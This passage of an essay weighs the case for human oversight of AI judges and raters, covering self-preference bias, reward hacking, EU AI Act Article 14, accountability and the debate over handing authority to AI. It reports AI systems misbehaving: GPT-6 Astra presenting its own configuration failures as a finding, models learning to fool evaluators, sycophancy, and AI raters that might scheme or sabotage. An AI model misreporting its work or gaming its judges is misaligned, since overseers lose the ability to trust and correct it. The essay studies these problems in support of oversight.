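A second argument would apply even to plain questions of fact. Every AI judge makes mistakes, and if people make different ones, a human verdict can expose a mistake that another AI judge would repeat. Shi and colleagues' trial gives this modest support, since people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other.

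People might correct for AI models' bias towards their own output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Greater capability may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased.

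Suppose a company asks a model to choose between a researcher's plan and the model's own. If the model picks its own plan even when the researcher's is better, the work will get worse while the model rates it as improving. A second copy of the model would probably make the same choice.

However, a model's preference for its own output is mainly a reason to use a different judge, which could be a model from another company. People may also have a similar bias. Epoch's staff wrote the standard and graded the work, so human work done in the house style had an advantage. Their judgement that the human work was better is still credible, because some of the models' failures were plain mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned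 no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

A harder objection is that when a weaker judge disagrees with a stronger one, the weaker judge is usually wrong. Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and people on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the people are right is

$$\frac{0.75\times0.05}{0.75\times0.05+0.25\times0.95}\approx 14\%$$

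A company that always sided with the people would lower its accuracy from 95% to 75%, but it could instead treat a disagreement as a reason to look more closely. In 1,000 verdicts, the AI judge would make 50 errors, and people would disagree with it 275 times. Those disagreements would include about 38 of the 50 errors, so a specialist could find three-quarters of the errors by checking little more than a quarter of the verdicts. If people were right on only 40% of the AI judge's errors, because both found the same questions hard, the disagreements would include only 20 of the 50.

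The independence argument also gets weaker as models improve. The top score in Epoch's October report was 65%, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. By October, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch had also partly automated that step in its daily work. Even if people and AI systems keep making different mistakes, a specialist who has to check hundreds of disagreements to find one error may no longer be worth the cost.

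### Making oversight harder to evade

Jain told a reporter in 2026 that involving people from the start makes a model less likely to learn to exploit gaps in its oversight. The reasoning is that when people and AI judge together, a trick has to fool both, so fewer tricks will work. *Human-AI Complementarity* suggests that such a team might resist reward hacking better than either alone, and that people might be harder to exploit in general.

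The best evidence against this comes from ordinary training on human feedback, which has involved people from the start. Wen and colleagues' models became better at convincing human evaluators that incorrect programs were correct, and users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Jain could reply that people in those cases were judging alone or in a hurry, whereas he wants to combine them with AI judges that have different weaknesses. That is plausible, but it still needs to be tested experimentally.

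No one seems to have directly tested whether including people as judges makes it harder for a model to learn to get bad work approved. A direct test would train copies of the same model with different judges: an AI system, people, people and an AI system together, and two different AI systems. The tasks would need reliable answers hidden from all the judges, so that researchers could count how often each copy got bad work approved. The test would need the pair of AI systems because adding any second judge might help, so a good result for people and an AI system together wouldn't by itself show that the people had made the difference. The routing trials don't answer the question, because they measured judges' accuracy without training a model to get work past those judges.

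It is also unclear how much human judgement would be enough. Suppose people check 1% of a model's attempts and catch half of the cheating in those attempts, or one cheat in 200 overall. If the model gains one point each time it cheats successfully, the penalty for being caught has to exceed 199 points for cheating to lose points on average. A reward model trained on the human verdicts could check every attempt, but it would also miss some kinds of cheating.

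Using people from the start also makes them less useful as auditors, for the same reason that training against an AI overseer spoils its audits. A developer who wants people in both roles would need to keep some reviewers out of training.

*Human-AI Complementarity* also argues that an AI rater might itself scheme and sabotage the ratings, perhaps to help the model it is rating. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have centuries of experience in deciding whom to trust with important decisions and in guarding against people who abuse that trust. Separation of duties, background checks and criminal penalties were designed for people, and nothing comparable exists yet for AI raters. This is a good reason to be cautious for now, though it would be weaker if researchers found a reliable way to tell whether a model was scheming.

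### Accountability and the law

When an AI system wrongly denies someone a loan, the applicant can demand an explanation from a person or a company, but can't hold the system responsible. A person can reasonably answer for a decision only if she could have understood and changed it. So someone should have both the responsibility for the decision and the power to intervene.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns part of this argument into law. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

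- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly, while staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely.

Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 concerns systems in use and doesn't require human raters in training, so a company could train a high-risk system entirely on AI ratings and still comply.

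*Human-AI Complementarity* calls complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14. That seems too strong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. A person may take over when the system fails, catch some of its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Only the last is complementarity, and oversight can reduce harm without it.

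Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 head scans and misses 50 bleeds. A radiologist reviews its work, catches 20 of the missed bleeds and raises 200 false alarms. The review lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, but it is still worthwhile if missing a bleed does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

The main objection is that many overseers can't really prevent harm, so their presence creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites research showing that oversight policies often neither prevent harm nor make clear who is accountable. A caseworker with 500 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Her involvement also makes it easier for others to avoid blame when a recommendation turns out to be wrong, because her employer can point to her signature and the company that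 built the system can point to the employer.

Banks responds that good oversight requires professionals to keep consulting one another and the system's developers, rather than each supervising a machine alone. Professionals learn to recognise bad decisions partly by arguing with colleagues, and an AI system that always sounds certain gives them less reason to ask anyone else. She cites a study in which leading models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Developers, for their part, can fix faults that nobody could correct case by case. Her approach also makes the organisation answerable for how it runs the system, which is fairer than blaming the person who approved a decision. However, it does little for a caseworker whose employer won't give her time to consult anyone.

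### Who should have the final say

The arguments so far are mostly about getting better results. Some people think humans should keep the final say even if the results are worse, because a decision about how people live is legitimate only if people made it or can undo it. For example, an accurate election forecast doesn't remove the need to hold the election. This view also gives a different answer to the objection about predicted committees, since predicting that people would consent to a decision doesn't mean they have consented to it.

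The leaders of several AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 over whether humans should keep authority over decisions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a growing belief among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

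Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that no gain in safety or efficiency would justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to run their own affairs. He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does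 not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Wang, Altman and Amodei all say they want people to remain in charge of society, and their companies are all building systems that do more and more work without supervision. They differ mainly over how much to delegate, and Amodei's distinction doesn't always settle that. For example, millions of judgements about which AI answer is better, used in training, determine how a model will treat everyone who uses it. Making them is closer to governing, even though each one looks like a task. Castro reports that Amodei does want meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build the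 next generation of AI, because capabilities might otherwise advance faster than people can control.

The strongest case for handing over decisions starts from self-driving cars. If they crash less often than human drivers, more people will die if we insist on human drivers. The same would be true of an AI system that diagnosed illness better than any doctor. A patient may refuse its advice about her own treatment, but a hospital that overrules it to preserve human authority would misdiagnose more of its patients.

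There are two good replies. The first is that crashes are easy to count, and people broadly agree that fewer is better. But nobody can yet count an AI overseer's failures on work that people can't check, so the evidence that would justify a handover is missing in the cases this debate is about. The second is that people can exercise authority over the rule instead of each case. Voters or regulators could set the conditions under which an AI system makes diagnoses, and keep the power to withdraw permission. This preserves self-determination without making a doctor overrule a better diagnosis.

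People could still lose that power without choosing to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will soon no longer understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run them have become too complicated. People who can't tell what a system is doing may keep the legal right to stop it but not know when to do so.

### The case for taking people out

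Someone could accept much of this and still have a strong case for removing people from oversight. Human review is expensive. If AI agents take a million actions a day and a specialist spends one minute on each, the reviews take nearly 17,000 hours and cost about $2.5 million a day at $150 an hour. One minute is also far too short to catch anything subtle, so the reviews would add very little safety.

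Human approval is also slow. An agent that needs approval at 200 points and waits five minutes each time is delayed by almost 17 hours. A competitor that skips the approvals will finish first. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance when an agent is repairing a security flaw that attackers have already found.

People are also less accurate judges than AI on a growing number of tasks. In the trials, some kinds of AI help, such as showing people the AI system's verdict with its reasoning, made them worse at catching its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* concedes that if AI alone consistently beats people and AI together, which it calls the default trajectory, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions. The worst problem is that a tired or deferential reviewer's signature makes everyone else less careful. A system that openly runs without human approval, with full liability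 on the company that runs it, might be safer than one with nominal approval.

This case is close to decisive against a rule that a person must approve every output, but much weaker against using people sparingly. Cost and speed matter little if a committee meets a few times a year, and low accuracy matters less when a human objection leads to an investigation instead of an automatic reversal. The point about liability also depends on someone outside the company being able to establish what went wrong, which requires people who understand the system.

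### Four jobs for a person

Much of the disagreement comes from treating human oversight as a single job. There are at least four, and each needs a different defence.

| Role | Arguments that support it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Values, authority | Time to deliberate, and freedom from steering by the AI system |
| Deciding uncertain cases | Independence | A way to find cases where people do better |
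| Auditing samples | Independence, evasion, values | Reviewers who can recognise a failure |
| Holding a veto | Accountability, authority | Information, time and a workable alternative |

Better AI judges threaten people's role in setting the standard less than their other roles. *Human-AI Complementarity* points out that even if AI raters did all the rating, people would still have to write the principles they follow. People can delegate the drafting to an AI, but the experts who adopted an agent's arbitrary preferences show how easily the AI could end up making the choices. A group could guard against this by agreeing on its answers to some test cases before it reads any draft.

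The argument for having people decide uncertain cases is the weakest in the long term, because it depends entirely on people judging those cases better than AI does. An organisation should keep measuring whether they do, and be willing to stop giving them these cases if they don't. But if a case is uncertain because reasonable people have different values, those who set the standard should decide it, because a more accurate judge won't settle a disagreement about values.

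Auditing remains useful even when the AI judge is better on average, since someone has to check that it is better and notice if that changes. But finding no errors in a sample is only weak evidence that there are no rare or well-hidden failures. *Human-AI Complementarity* also predicts that reliable expert answers will become harder to collect, and notes that some areas, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. Auditors will then need help from AI systems, preferably ones that had no part in producing or judging the work.

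A veto works best when it lets a reviewer stop an action but doesn't let her approve whatever she likes. Stopping a good action by mistake usually just causes a delay, whereas a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, a human reviewer stopped a harmful contribution from an AI agent. One success can't show how often reviewers would miss such contributions, but it shows that a person with the power to refuse can make a difference. Reviewers need to be able to use that power in practice as well as in law. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can't easily switch off the system that replaced them, even if the law allows it.
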